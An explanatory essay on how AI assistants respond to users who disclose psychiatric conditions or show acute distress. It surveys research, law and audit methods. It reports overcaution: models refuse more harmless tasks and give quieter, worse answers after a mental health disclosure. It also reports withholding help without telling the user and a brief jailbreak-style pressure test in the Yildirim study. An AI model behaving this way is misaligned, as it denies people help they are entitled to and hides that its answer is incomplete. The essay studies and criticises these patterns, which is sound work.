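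OpenAI may have been right that the other model handled distress better, but someone who has talked to one model for months will notice a change in its manner and may conclude that they said something wrong. Judd and colleagues warn that a person can experience an unexplained change after a disclosure as stigma, and then stop seeking help. A short notice in the conversation would have prevented much of the anger. It is also unclear how much the hidden measures in consumer apps achieve. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps than through developer interfaces, though it didn't test rerouting separately.

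There are reasonable arguments for saying less. Someone who believes people are watching them may become more frightened if an assistant says that a classifier has flagged their messages. A person set on getting an answer can use a detailed explanation to work out what to hide. And telling a healthy user they seem manic insults them on thin evidence.

These are mostly arguments against giving a diagnosis, and they don't justify concealing that an answer is incomplete. An assistant can tell the traveller: "I'm not going to look up flights just yet. You said you haven't slept for two nights. How are you feeling?" This repeats what the traveller wrote without naming a condition, and it gives them something specific to correct, for example by explaining that they were up with a new baby.

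Being open about a refusal also reduces the harm of refusing needlessly, because the user can look elsewhere at once. If that harm falls from 2 to 1, the threshold above which refusing is better than asking the safety question falls from 2.6% to 1.3%. But someone at risk can look elsewhere too, which reduces the benefit of refusing. When the information is easy to find, hiding the refusal protects that person very little, so the assistant should tell the user that it is refusing. When the information is dangerous and hard to find, the assistant can say that it is withholding something without saying where to look.

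Companies also have to tell users about features they must set up in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) found that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about one such feature, Trusted Contact. A colleague then opened a new account, and the setup didn't mention it either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it suggested she was thinking of another app and corrected itself only when she insisted.

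OpenAI reported "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers. It told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available by voice, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who seems to be in serious distress. But by then the person may be in no state to choose a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer to offer it to all users before any emergency. People in peer support groups run by Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's log, had asked for something similar, a contact they could choose while thinking clearly.

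Those people already talk to others about their suicidal thoughts. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who have never told anyone may be more reluctant, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. Rottenberg might well have left the setting blank. For someone like her, an assistant could offer to help write a first message to a friend and let her decide whether to send it.

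## Keeping people with psychiatric conditions from being treated worse

A rule that reacts to signs of mania or suicidal crisis will affect people with psychiatric conditions most. Some will be in danger at the time, but many will have mentioned an illness in passing, perhaps a month ago, and will only want help with a spreadsheet. Researchers have begun to measure whether merely mentioning an illness changes the help people get.

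### One added sentence

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight models on AgentHarm, a set of 176 tasks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as web search. The tasks come in matching harmful and harmless versions, and the models attempted both under three conditions. In the first, the request included no information about the user. In the second, it began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films and sometimes travels. In the third, the same biography ended with "I have a mental health condition." Automated judges checked each run for refusals and scored how much of the task the agent had completed.

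| Model | Harmless tasks refused, no biography | With biography | With biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 11.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
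| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Opus refused 49 of the 176 harmless tasks with no information about the user, 67 with the biography, and 81 with both the biography and the disclosure. The biography, which contains nothing more sensitive than an interest in films, accounts for 18 of the 32 extra refusals.

The other 14 refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. The experiment compared eight models, which made it more likely that at least one would show a striking difference by chance. After Yildirim corrected for this, the disclosure's added effect on harmless tasks wasn't statistically reliable for any model. The harmless tasks are also counterparts of malicious ones, so the results don't show that Opus refuses nearly half of what people with a mental illness ask of it. Still, the experiment doesn't rule out an effect, and 14 needless refusals would be a serious loss if the disclosure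 caused them.

The extra caution made Opus only slightly safer. It refused 166 of the harmful tasks with no biography, 167 with the biography and 168 with the disclosure. So with the sentence about mental health, it refused one more harmful task and 14 more harmless ones than with the biography alone. DeepSeek, which had more room to improve, went from refusing 47.7% of harmful tasks to 61.9% without refusing more harmless ones, though the biography again accounted for most of the increase.

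Users can get less help even when a model doesn't refuse. GPT-5.2's average score on harmless tasks fell from 62.3% to 51.9% between the first condition and the last, while its refusals rose by less than five percentage points, so some users presumably got worse answers rather than refusals.

Yildirim also added text meant to pressure the models into carrying out the harmful tasks. DeepSeek then refused none of them, with or without the disclosure, while the three Claude models refused slightly more often with the disclosure. A company couldn't rely on this increase as a safeguard, since anyone with bad intentions can leave out the disclosure.

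For DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet, the experiment also tested disclosures of a chronic health condition and a physical disability. On harmless tasks, neither reliably lowered scores compared with the biography alone. The mental health disclosure lowered them by 3.6 points for DeepSeek and 5.0 for Sonnet. Both drops were statistically significant after correction for three models, but not in the main analysis, which corrected for eight. On harmful tasks, only the physical disability disclosure had a reliable effect, and only for DeepSeek. Together, these results are only weak evidence that models react to mental illness in particular, and the comparison didn't include Opus.

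### Worse answers without a refusal

The clearest example of how a disclosure can change advice comes from research on autism, though autism isn't a mental illness. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) collected 345,000 answers from six older models to everyday questions, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to advise turning down a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave that advice 15.5% of the time without the disclosure and 74.4% with it. Most of the models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and unfamiliar things.

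Wohn and colleagues then interviewed 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice considerate, and others found it infantilising. One said it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". A user who gets such advice cannot know that someone else was told to go to the party.

People describing their own symptoms may also get less informative answers than professionals do. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) presented the same 19 cases to 41 models, worded as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe them. When asked simply what they would recommend for binge-eating disorder, the models mentioned the only drug with US approval for the condition in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. The figure for patients rose to 79% when they asked specifically about medication, so the models would usually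 discuss the drug with patients who already knew to ask about medication.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a disclosure, because the clinician's version named the diagnosis in terse medical language while the patient's version was casual and misspelled. There are also sensible reasons to talk to a prescriber differently. But a patient who is never told that an approved treatment exists misses useful information.

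Models have also given users worse service because of traits unrelated to health. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. An early Claude Opus model refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some of its refusals were openly mocking. It also refused to answer these users' questions on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users. The biographies were caricatures and the models are long out of date, so the numbers are weak evidence about current assistants.

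People with other disabilities may also get worse answers. *AccessEval* (2025) found that answers were worse when questions mentioned physical or sensory disabilities, and that overall quality fell by over 42% for mobility impairments.

### Where the difference might come from

A model may have learned stigma from its training text, which includes a lot of prejudice about mental illness. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examines hateful text from an older model, Mistral 7B, which researchers had repeatedly told to make its own output more toxic. The starting prompts were about nationalities, religions and ethnic groups, but the model kept bringing up people with mental illnesses unprompted.

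Stigma is subtler in newer models. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models questions about fictional people, such as whether they would want the person to marry into their family, and examined the reasoning as well as the answers. One model accepted a woman with depression because her condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to reject her. Even when a character had only ordinary worries and the occasional bad night, some of the reasoning treated these as symptoms, especially when the model was playing a therapist.

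Claude Opus 4.5 did this least, but it also judged every model's reasoning, including its own. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, ran and funded the research. Stigma in reasoning about a fictional character doesn't show that a model will refuse to help a real user.

A cruder possibility is that the words "mental health" trigger a safety filter that makes the model more cautious, no matter whom the words describe. Or the caution may be deliberate, because the developer trained the model to treat a disclosure as a sign of vulnerability. Yildirim mentions both explanations and adds that any extra text may change how much weight a model gives to the rest of the prompt. This last explanation best fits the biography's effect, since project coordinators are not known to face stigma.

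A developer could tell these explanations apart because they predict different behavior. If the cause is a keyword trigger, the assistant should also react to "my brother has a mental health condition". If it is stigma, the assistant should treat users worse after they mention schizophrenia than after they mention mild anxiety, particularly on tasks that involve other people's safety. If it is sensible caution, the assistant should be more careful when an answer could hurt the user, but not when they ask for a train timetable. The explanations also call for different remedies. A developer can fix a bad filter in an afternoon, while correcting stigma would take retraining. Deliberate caution is a company policy, so someone there has to justify it.

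### When the assistant remembers

In these experiments, the disclosure came with the request. An assistant with memory can also carry it into later requests where it is irrelevant.

How the assistant words a memory may matter as much as whether it keeps one. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine leading models on medical notes and found that all of them tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes used stigmatising language. Although the study used clinical notes, an assistant that saves "user is paranoid and unstable" may bias its later answers in the same way. This is another reason to save the user's own words and the date instead.

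Remembering a user's condition can also make an assistant too lenient. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that memories of a user's emotional state or circumstances can make a dangerous request seem more understandable, and so more acceptable. Deleting every mention of mental health from memory would prevent both this leniency and the over-caution, but the assistant would forget things that users want it to know.

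A better approach is to restrict what the assistant stores about users and when it uses that information. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that systems shouldn't treat guesses about users as reliable memories unless someone has verified them and the user has control. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) proposes sorting memories into eleven areas of life, with health separate from areas such as travel plans or work. An assistant could then write a cover letter without consulting the health memories, but use them when the user asks about side effects.

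### What people lose, and what they learn to hide

People with psychiatric conditions often have to mention them to get useful help. Someone who takes lithium needs to know which common painkillers are safe with it, and can't ask without revealing the prescription. An employee who wants to start work later because of morning sedation has to explain this in a letter to their manager. Disability benefit forms ask how severe the applicant's symptoms get, so an honest draft describes the worst days in detail and may read like a message from someone in crisis. If an assistant responds to that draft evasively, the applicant gets worse help with a form that is especially important to get right.

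Users say such refusals can be upsetting. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten professionals. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to wonder what the system might do with what he had told it. Another user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing". He thought the advice was easier to take because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

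The professionals rated refusals as slightly more helpful than the users did (4.07 versus 3.64 on a seven-point scale). The sample was small, so the difference may be due to chance.

Many people with psychiatric conditions already limit what they use chatbots for. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in Britain, who valued chatbots because they could disclose things at their own pace without feeling judged. They used chatbots for everyday worries and loneliness but considered them inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts.

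Users who stop disclosing a psychiatric condition to avoid worse help also lose advice that should change with their circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann (2025) had evaluators rate health and finance advice from three models. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated its safety 5 out of 7, while those who knew the user was highly vulnerable rated the same advice 3. Giving the models the details that people say they would disclose didn't fully close the gap, so the models weren't making good use of the information. A company that wants users to be candid has to make sure that disclosing more gets them better answers.

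### Whether a higher refusal rate is discrimination

People with bipolar disorder are manic more often than other people, so even a perfect detector of mania would flag them more often. Whether this is unfair to them depends on what the assistant bases its decision to help on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of every 10,000 users with bipolar disorder are manic in a given week, compared with 7 of every 10,000 other users. Suppose also that a detector of acute signs catches 90% of the users who are manic and wrongly flags 1% of those who aren't.

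| | Users with bipolar disorder | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Manic this week | 200 | 7 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 6 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 100 |
| All flags | 278 | 106 |

The detector flags people with bipolar disorder 2.6 times as often, but anyone who is well has a 1% chance of a false alarm, whichever group they are in. If all 10,000 people in the first column disclosed their diagnosis, a rule based on the diagnosis itself would flag them all, and 9,800 of those flags would be false alarms.

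The case for accepting unequal rates is that the risk is also unequal. If a company adjusted its detector until both groups had the same number of flags, it would miss more manic people, most of whom would have bipolar disorder. Insurers charge young drivers more because of their average risk, and most people tolerate it. Kempermann's results also suggest that treating everyone identically can be less safe for the most vulnerable people.

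The case against relying on a group average is that it may not describe the person who gets refused. A careful young driver can at least see the high premium and look for a cheaper insurer, whereas a user may never learn that disclosing a psychiatric condition changed the assistant's answer. People with these conditions already meet this kind of suspicion from employers, landlords and doctors, so another refusal harms them more than it would harm someone else. The average may also be a poor predictor of the particular harm the assistant is trying to prevent, as it is with violence.

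Both arguments seem right, but about different rules. Unequal rates are defensible if they come from acute signs and people who are well face the same risk of error in both groups, but not if they come from a diagnosis alone. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, a 2026 audit of emergency triage, makes the same distinction. It separates clear bias from factors that can properly affect a decision, for which clinicians have to review whether a change in urgency was appropriate.

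The case is harder when a user has disclosed a diagnosis and also shows acute signs. Under the invented figures, a user with bipolar disorder has a 2% chance of being manic before any cue. If that user sends the Iceland message, and its signs are again 500 times as common in people who are manic, the chance rises to about 91%, compared with 26% for a user with no known diagnosis. On the values used earlier for that trip, refusing becomes better than mentioning the lost sleep and finding the flights once the chance passes about 49%. An assistant that followed the arithmetic would therefore refuse the user with the diagnosis and help the other, although both had sent the same message.

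On these numbers, the assistant would be judging the risk correctly, but it would also be penalising one traveller for being honest. People who heard about it would stop mentioning the diagnosis, which would put the estimate back at 26%. The assistant could make better use of the disclosure by asking, for example, whether this is how an episode usually starts for them. Someone who has lived with the illness for years can often answer that when a stranger can't. An alarming answer would give the assistant a reason to hold off that doesn't rest on the diagnosis.

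### American law

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 prohibits disability discrimination by "public accommodations", which are private businesses open to the public, such as shops, hotels and doctors' offices. It covers mental impairments that substantially limit a major life activity, and protects people whom a business wrongly regards as impaired.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a business may turn away someone who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk to the health or safety of others that the business can't eliminate by changing its practices or providing aids. Federal regulations require the business to assess the individual, based on current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. It has to consider the nature, duration and severity of the risk, how likely an injury is, and whether reasonable changes would reduce the risk. A rule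 triggered by the word "schizophrenia" would meet none of these requirements, because it would apply without any assessment of the person or the risk.

For businesses serving the public, the direct-threat test in the Americans with Disabilities Act covers only danger to other people. Employers may also consider danger to the worker, under a regulation that the Supreme Court upheld in *Chevron v. Echazabal* in 2002. An AI company that withheld an answer to protect the user would therefore have to rely on a separate provision that allows legitimate safety requirements. Those requirements must be based on actual risks, not on stereotypes or generalisations about disabled people.

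Courts haven't settled whether any of this applies to a chatbot. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a business with no physical premises is a public accommodation. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, which is covered by the Ninth Circuit, and that court requires a connection to a physical place. California's own Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to online businesses, but someone who can't show a breach of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act has to prove intentional discrimination. Intent would be easier to prove if a company had a written rule about diagnoses than if its rule were about acute signs. No court seems to have decided whether refusing to answer a single question denies someone equal use of a service.

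### British law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 distinguishes between a diagnosis and an acute sign in almost the same way. It applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, paid or free. A mental impairment counts as a disability if it has a substantial and long-term effect on someone's ability to carry out normal daily activities. Long-term generally means at least twelve months, but an effect that is likely to recur counts as continuing, and effects are assessed as they would be without treatment. Someone whose bipolar disorder is well controlled by medication can therefore qualify, while someone in a brief first episode may not.

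Treating someone less favourably because of the disability itself is direct discrimination, and a service provider can't justify it, however good its motives. The same applies to people wrongly thought to have a disability. A rule that refused certain requests from anyone who disclosed schizophrenia would very probably be direct discrimination.

It is a separate wrong to treat a disabled person unfavourably because of something that arises from the disability, such as rapid messages sent without sleep during a manic episode. The provider has a defence if the treatment is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing a suicide is clearly a legitimate aim, but proportionality is harder to show if a question or a warning would have worked as well as a refusal. The provider also has a defence if it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to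 know. That defence is harder to use for a company that runs software to detect disabilities.

Service providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which could plausibly include letting users correct a mistaken note about their mental health. Courts haven't settled how far the Act applies to a chatbot that a foreign company runs from abroad.

### European Union law

EU-wide law on disability discrimination mainly covers employment and leaves most services to the member states. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to chatbot users.

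The GDPR treats health data as a special category that companies may not process unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, but someone who types "I have bipolar disorder" while asking about flights has not clearly consented to having it affect later answers. Another exception covers a person's vital interests, but only when they are physically or legally unable to consent. The EU's Court of Justice has held that information can fall into a special category even if it reveals something sensitive only by inference, so a stored flag for possible mania is probably health data, even if it is wrong. Users can ask to see such data and have mistakes corrected.

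The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company allowed to make such decisions generally has to let the person obtain human review and contest the result. The regulation's examples are automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human involvement. Declining to list flights probably isn't significant enough, but closing the account of someone who relies on it for work might be, and it is unclear where between the two a court would draw the line. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept tighter limits for health data.

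The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This might cover an assistant that encouraged a manic user to keep spending, but it wouldn't cover one that refused to help them spend, because the Act's prohibition is on exploitation rather than unequal service.

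The Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. Under the European Commission's guidance, inferring emotions from written text falls outside the definition, so these rules don't protect someone typing to an assistant. They might protect someone speaking to an assistant that picks up on rapid speech, although it is unclear whether mania or suicidal risk counts as an emotion or intention.

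## Checking whether a policy works and is fair

A company can write a policy that complies with all of these laws and still run an assistant that treats people with bipolar disorder worse than other users, because models don't reliably follow the rules their developers write. Someone therefore has to test what the assistant does. The steps below start with inexpensive tests that anyone with access to a model can run and end with tests that need the company's own data.

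### Write the policy as a claim that could be wrong

A testable policy names a cue, a type of request, and how the cue may change the answer. "Respond sensitively to vulnerable users" is too vague for any test to contradict. For the trip to Iceland, a testable policy might read: "Users who disclose bipolar disorder get the flights they ask for as often as anyone else, to within two percentage points. Users who show acute signs of mania get a remark about their lack of sleep, and then the flights." A company that prefers the reply OpenAI approved in 2025 would write that the second group gets no flights, which can also be tested.

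The policy needs the two-point margin because no finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal. It should also list the cues that must never reduce help, such as a diagnosis, the name of a medication, or a note about a crisis that ended months ago.

A disclosure should sometimes change the answer, as when someone who takes lithium asks about painkillers. Testers should exclude such requests from the equal-treatment comparison and check separately whether the disclosure improves the answer.

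The company should file the claim before anyone runs the test. Otherwise people will be tempted to decide which comparison mattered after seeing the results.

### Build a grid of matched pairs

A matched-pair test sends a model the same request twice, changing only one cue, and compares the two responses. The table shows the pattern a sound policy should produce across three types of request.

| Request | No cue | Disclosure only | Acute signs |
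|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as a soup recipe | Full answer | Same answer | Same answer, perhaps with a kind question |
| Dual-use, such as where to buy rope | Full answer | Same answer | Whatever the policy specifies, such as a question about safety first |
| Dangerous, such as a request for suicide methods | Refusal, with support | Same refusal | Same refusal, with more support |

Different departures from this pattern have different causes. If disclosing a diagnosis is enough to make the soup recipe worse, the assistant is treating the diagnosis as a danger. If only acute signs make the recipe worse, one alarming remark is making the assistant cautious about unrelated requests. If the answer about rope never changes, the assistant either misses the acute signs or doesn't follow the rule. If the assistant answers dangerous requests from users who give no cue, the company has a problem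 with the content it allows for everyone, and a rule about mental states won't fix it.

Testers need the harmless row because an assistant can do well on dangerous requests by refusing nearly everything. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash, the mental health chatbot, and three versions of GPT-5 the 30 suicide-related questions from the RAND study. Ash almost never answered the riskiest questions directly. But it directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians rated very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. A narrow scope may suit a mental health app, but it would be a serious fault in a general assistant.

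The grid also needs controls. In Yildirim's experiment, a bland biography changed the models' behaviour even without mentioning mental health, so the fair comparison is between two biographies that differ only by the sentence about mental health. It also helps to send some requests twice unchanged, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

*Food Noise & False Safety*, a 2026 evaluation of questions related to eating disorders, uses a similar design. It combines each user context with each type of request and reports refusals separately for each cue. It classed 64.3% of replies as total refusals and only 0.24% as partial ones. The models may have rarely given partial answers, but a program that looks for refusals can also easily miss a reply that leaves something out. For the Iceland request, testers should check directly whether the reply contains any flights.

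Testers also have to decide whether to count a clarifying question as a refusal. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which compares how models treat users from different social groups, does so because a real need for more information would affect every group equally, so extra questions for one group are an unfair burden. That is a reasonable objection to asking only people with a diagnosis why they want rope. But when the policy requires the assistant to ask, testers should record the question separately from refusals, reply with an innocent explanation, and see whether the assistant then helps.

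If a language model does the grading, it shouldn't be given the cue. Yildirim's grader wasn't given the biographies, so it couldn't score a reply more harshly because the user had mentioned an illness. The same grader must also score both replies in every pair. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of 20 models on mental health conversations, three automated judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the most lenient scored them about 12 points higher than the strictest on a 100-point scale. That gap is larger than most of the differences an audit would look for.

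People should check a sample of the automated grades. A simple random sample may contain hardly any refusals, so in *Dialect vs Demographics*, reviewers checked 504 replies chosen to cover each model, each topic, and both refusals and answers.

### Work out whether a difference is real

In most pairs, the model does the same thing both times, so these pairs provide no information about the cue's effect. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the pairs in which the model's behaviour changed. If the cue has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to have changed in either direction.

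Claude Opus 4.5 refused 14 more of Yildirim's 176 harmless tasks when the biography included the mental health disclosure, a rise of 8 percentage points. The reported p-value of 0.013 is possible only if the model newly refused 21 tasks and newly accepted 7. A fair coin tossed 28 times would give a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 1.3% of the time. This p-value comes from comparing the model's two answers to each task. If we treated the two sets of answers as coming from unrelated tasks, it would be about 0.13.

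Yildirim tested eight models, though. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one would show a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, even if a disclosure affected none of the models. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplying each by the number of tests divided by its rank. Opus had the smallest, so its corrected value is 0.0125 × 8 ÷ 1, or 0.100. If a researcher accepted every result with a corrected value up to 0.100, about a tenth of them could be expected to be false. The usual limit is a twentieth, so the result for Opus is not statistically significant after correction.

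Someone who had named Opus in advance as the only model of interest could have used the uncorrected p-value of 0.013. A company that audits one model can also use an uncorrected p-value, unless it tries twenty different disclosures and reports only the most striking result.

A test can also be too small to detect a real difference. Let d be the share of pairs in which the model's behaviour changes, and r the net rise in refusals. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed is roughly

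n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − r²))² ÷ r²

If the behaviour changes in 10% of pairs, 6% towards refusal and 4% away from it, the net rise is 2 points and the test needs about 1,960 pairs. It needs about 490 pairs for a 4-point rise and about 7,850 for a 1-point rise. Even for an effect as large as the one for Opus, it needs about 195 pairs, or about 320 with a strict correction for eight models, so 176 tasks were slightly too few.

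For the same reason, a finding of "no significant difference" may be only weak evidence of equal treatment. If 10% of 176 pairs change and the changes cancel out exactly, the true effect could still plausibly be a rise of nearly 5 points. With 1,960 pairs, the uncertainty shrinks to about 1.4 points either way, small enough to support a claim that treatment is equal to within 2 points.

The test requests have to differ from one another. Stamatis and colleagues asked each of their 30 questions 100 times, which measures a model's behaviour on those questions very precisely but gives little evidence about its behaviour on others. GPT-5.1 answered directly 13.7% of the time in the highest-risk category, and nearly all of those answers were to one of the category's six questions. If testers repeat requests, their analysis has to account for the repetition. Judd and colleagues, for example, used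 a statistical model that gave each therapist and each scripted statement its own baseline.

### Test long conversations and memory

Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish tests of a single message, a whole conversation, several conversations, and an account. A grid of single messages covers only the first. Testers can extend it by keeping the request fixed and putting the cue in the same message, twenty messages back, in last week's chat, or in a stored note. The policy should specify how long each cue may affect the answers, so that testers can check whether the effect ends on time. For example, when Ash's classifier confirms a risk, the app monitors the chatbot's replies more strictly for up to five turns or until the session ends. A tester could ask a harmless question on the sixth turn and compare the answer with the usual one.

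The order of events can matter too. Judd and colleagues put their seven risk factors in a different order for each invented client, so that they wouldn't confuse the effect of conversation length with the effect of whichever disclosure came last. They used five of the 5,040 possible orders.

Testers should also check whether the assistant changes its response when the user explains an apparent warning sign. After it has reacted to a mention of two sleepless nights, the simulated user can explain that they have a new baby and ask for the flights again. If the assistant still refuses, the user has no practical way to correct it.

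Testers can check the effect of stored notes by planting a mistaken one in a test account, such as "possible suicidal intent" for someone who was moving house, and then running the harmless and dual-use rows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the model also received safety information from earlier chats. Those tests measure whether it responds safely to people who may be dangerous or in danger. Planting a false note would measure whether the same feature makes the model less helpful to people who are neither.

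### Sample real conversations

Test messages reflect what testers imagine users write, so a company has to look at real traffic to learn what happens in practice. The relevant messages are very rare there. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain about ten.

Stratified sampling makes the search more efficient. Reviewers group messages by how likely they are to be relevant, read a larger share of the likelier groups, and then weight the results to represent all traffic. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million messages show signs of mania, and a detector flags 10,000 messages, including 900 of the relevant ones. If clinicians read 1,000 of the flagged messages, they should find about 90 relevant ones. Counting each of these as ten gives an estimate of about 900 relevant messages among those flagged.

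The 100 messages that the detector missed are much harder to count, because they are scattered among 9,990,000 others. Clinicians who read a random sample of 10,000 of those will usually find none. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of n cases contains no examples, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Here that is 0.03%, or about 3,000 missed messages. So the company still can't tell whether its detector catches nearly everything or only about 23%.

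Stamatis and colleagues ran into this problem. A language model flagged 800 of 20,000 real conversations, and clinicians read the flagged ones that the app's own safety classifier had missed. They confirmed three cases in which someone had mentioned self-harm and the app gave no crisis resources. The researchers call the failure rate they found a lower bound, because clinicians didn't review the 19,200 unflagged conversations. If clinicians read 600 of those at random and found no risk, then by the same rule of thumb, up to 0.5% of the 19,200, or nearly 100 conversations, could still contain risk, though the app might have handled most of them well.

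A company can narrow the range by reading more of the messages that fell just below the detector's threshold, and more from users who later said something alarming. It can also run a second, separately built detector. If one detector finds 900 relevant messages, the other finds 800, and 720 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 900 × 800 ÷ 720, or 1,000. This assumes that the detectors miss different messages. If both miss people who only hint at what they feel, the true total is higher. These checks require strangers to read private conversations, so the company should collect no more than it needs and remove names first.

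### Measure false alarms by group, and follow what happens

To check fairness, auditors should measure the false alarm rate as the share of people who are well whom the system flags. They should compare this rate between people with and without a psychiatric condition. They should also compare it for autistic people, people writing in a second language, and religious users, because their style or beliefs can mislead a detector. If the true rates in two groups are 1% and 2%, an audit needs about 2,300 people who are well in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Ash audit of real conversations measured only misses and left false alarms to later research.

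Even an accurate flag is useful only if the assistant's response to it helps. Deaths are too rare for a company to test this directly. If one user in 10,000 died by suicide each year and a policy prevented a fifth of those deaths, a trial would need to follow about 3.5 million people in each group for a year, and the company would have to find out who had died.

To measure more practical outcomes, a company can ask a random sample of consenting users a week later whether they got what they needed elsewhere, whether they contacted anyone, and whether they would mention their feelings to the assistant again. It can also track whether users disclose their feelings less often after a rule changes, which may be an early sign that they are hiding things. Return visits alone are hard to interpret, since someone may stay away because the assistant offended them or because they called a friend.

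Following the correct procedure is different from helping the user. In one of the three failures in the Ash audit, the chatbot talked a user through an urge to self-harm but gave no crisis number. The user commented that the urge had gone away and that the chatbot had helped a great deal. One comment doesn't show that leaving out the number was right, but a procedural score would not have recorded the benefit the user reported.

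### What OpenAI's scores measure

In its best-known result, from October 2025, OpenAI scored its new GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the model complied with the desired behaviour 92.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the August version. On the company's test for suicide and self-harm, compliance rose from 77% to 91%.

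OpenAI states that these scores don't represent ordinary traffic, because it chose conversations likely to produce bad replies. That choice also affects the comparison between models. If a tester collects the conversations in which an old model did worst, a new model that is no better overall will still seem to improve on them. This effect probably doesn't explain all of a gain as large as 65 points, but that figure probably overstates the improvement.

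Compliance also means following OpenAI's own rules. A reply that leaves out the flights to Iceland would count as a success, so the score can't help anyone decide whether leaving them out is right.

Clinicians counted 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o on mental health, and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How good that agreement is depends on how often they would agree by chance. If they judged half of all replies undesired, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74%, the middle of the range, would be about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If they judged only a fifth undesired, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 74% would be less than a fifth of the way.

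Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. Judd and colleagues used five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply invites the person to keep talking. When they reanalysed ratings from earlier research that used the same questions, the average chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.73. In the Ash audit, two psychologists agreed on 97% of cases when they judged only whether a conversation contained risk and whether the model gave crisis resources. An audit of withholding can likewise check whether the reply included what the user asked for and, if not, whether the assistant told them.

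### What Anthropic's scores measure

In December 2025, Anthropic published several kinds of results for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The figures in the table are for appropriate responses, except in the row on harmless requests.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
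| Conversations with several turns | 56% | 86% | 78% |
| Continuing real conversations, some already going badly | 36% | 91% | 73% |

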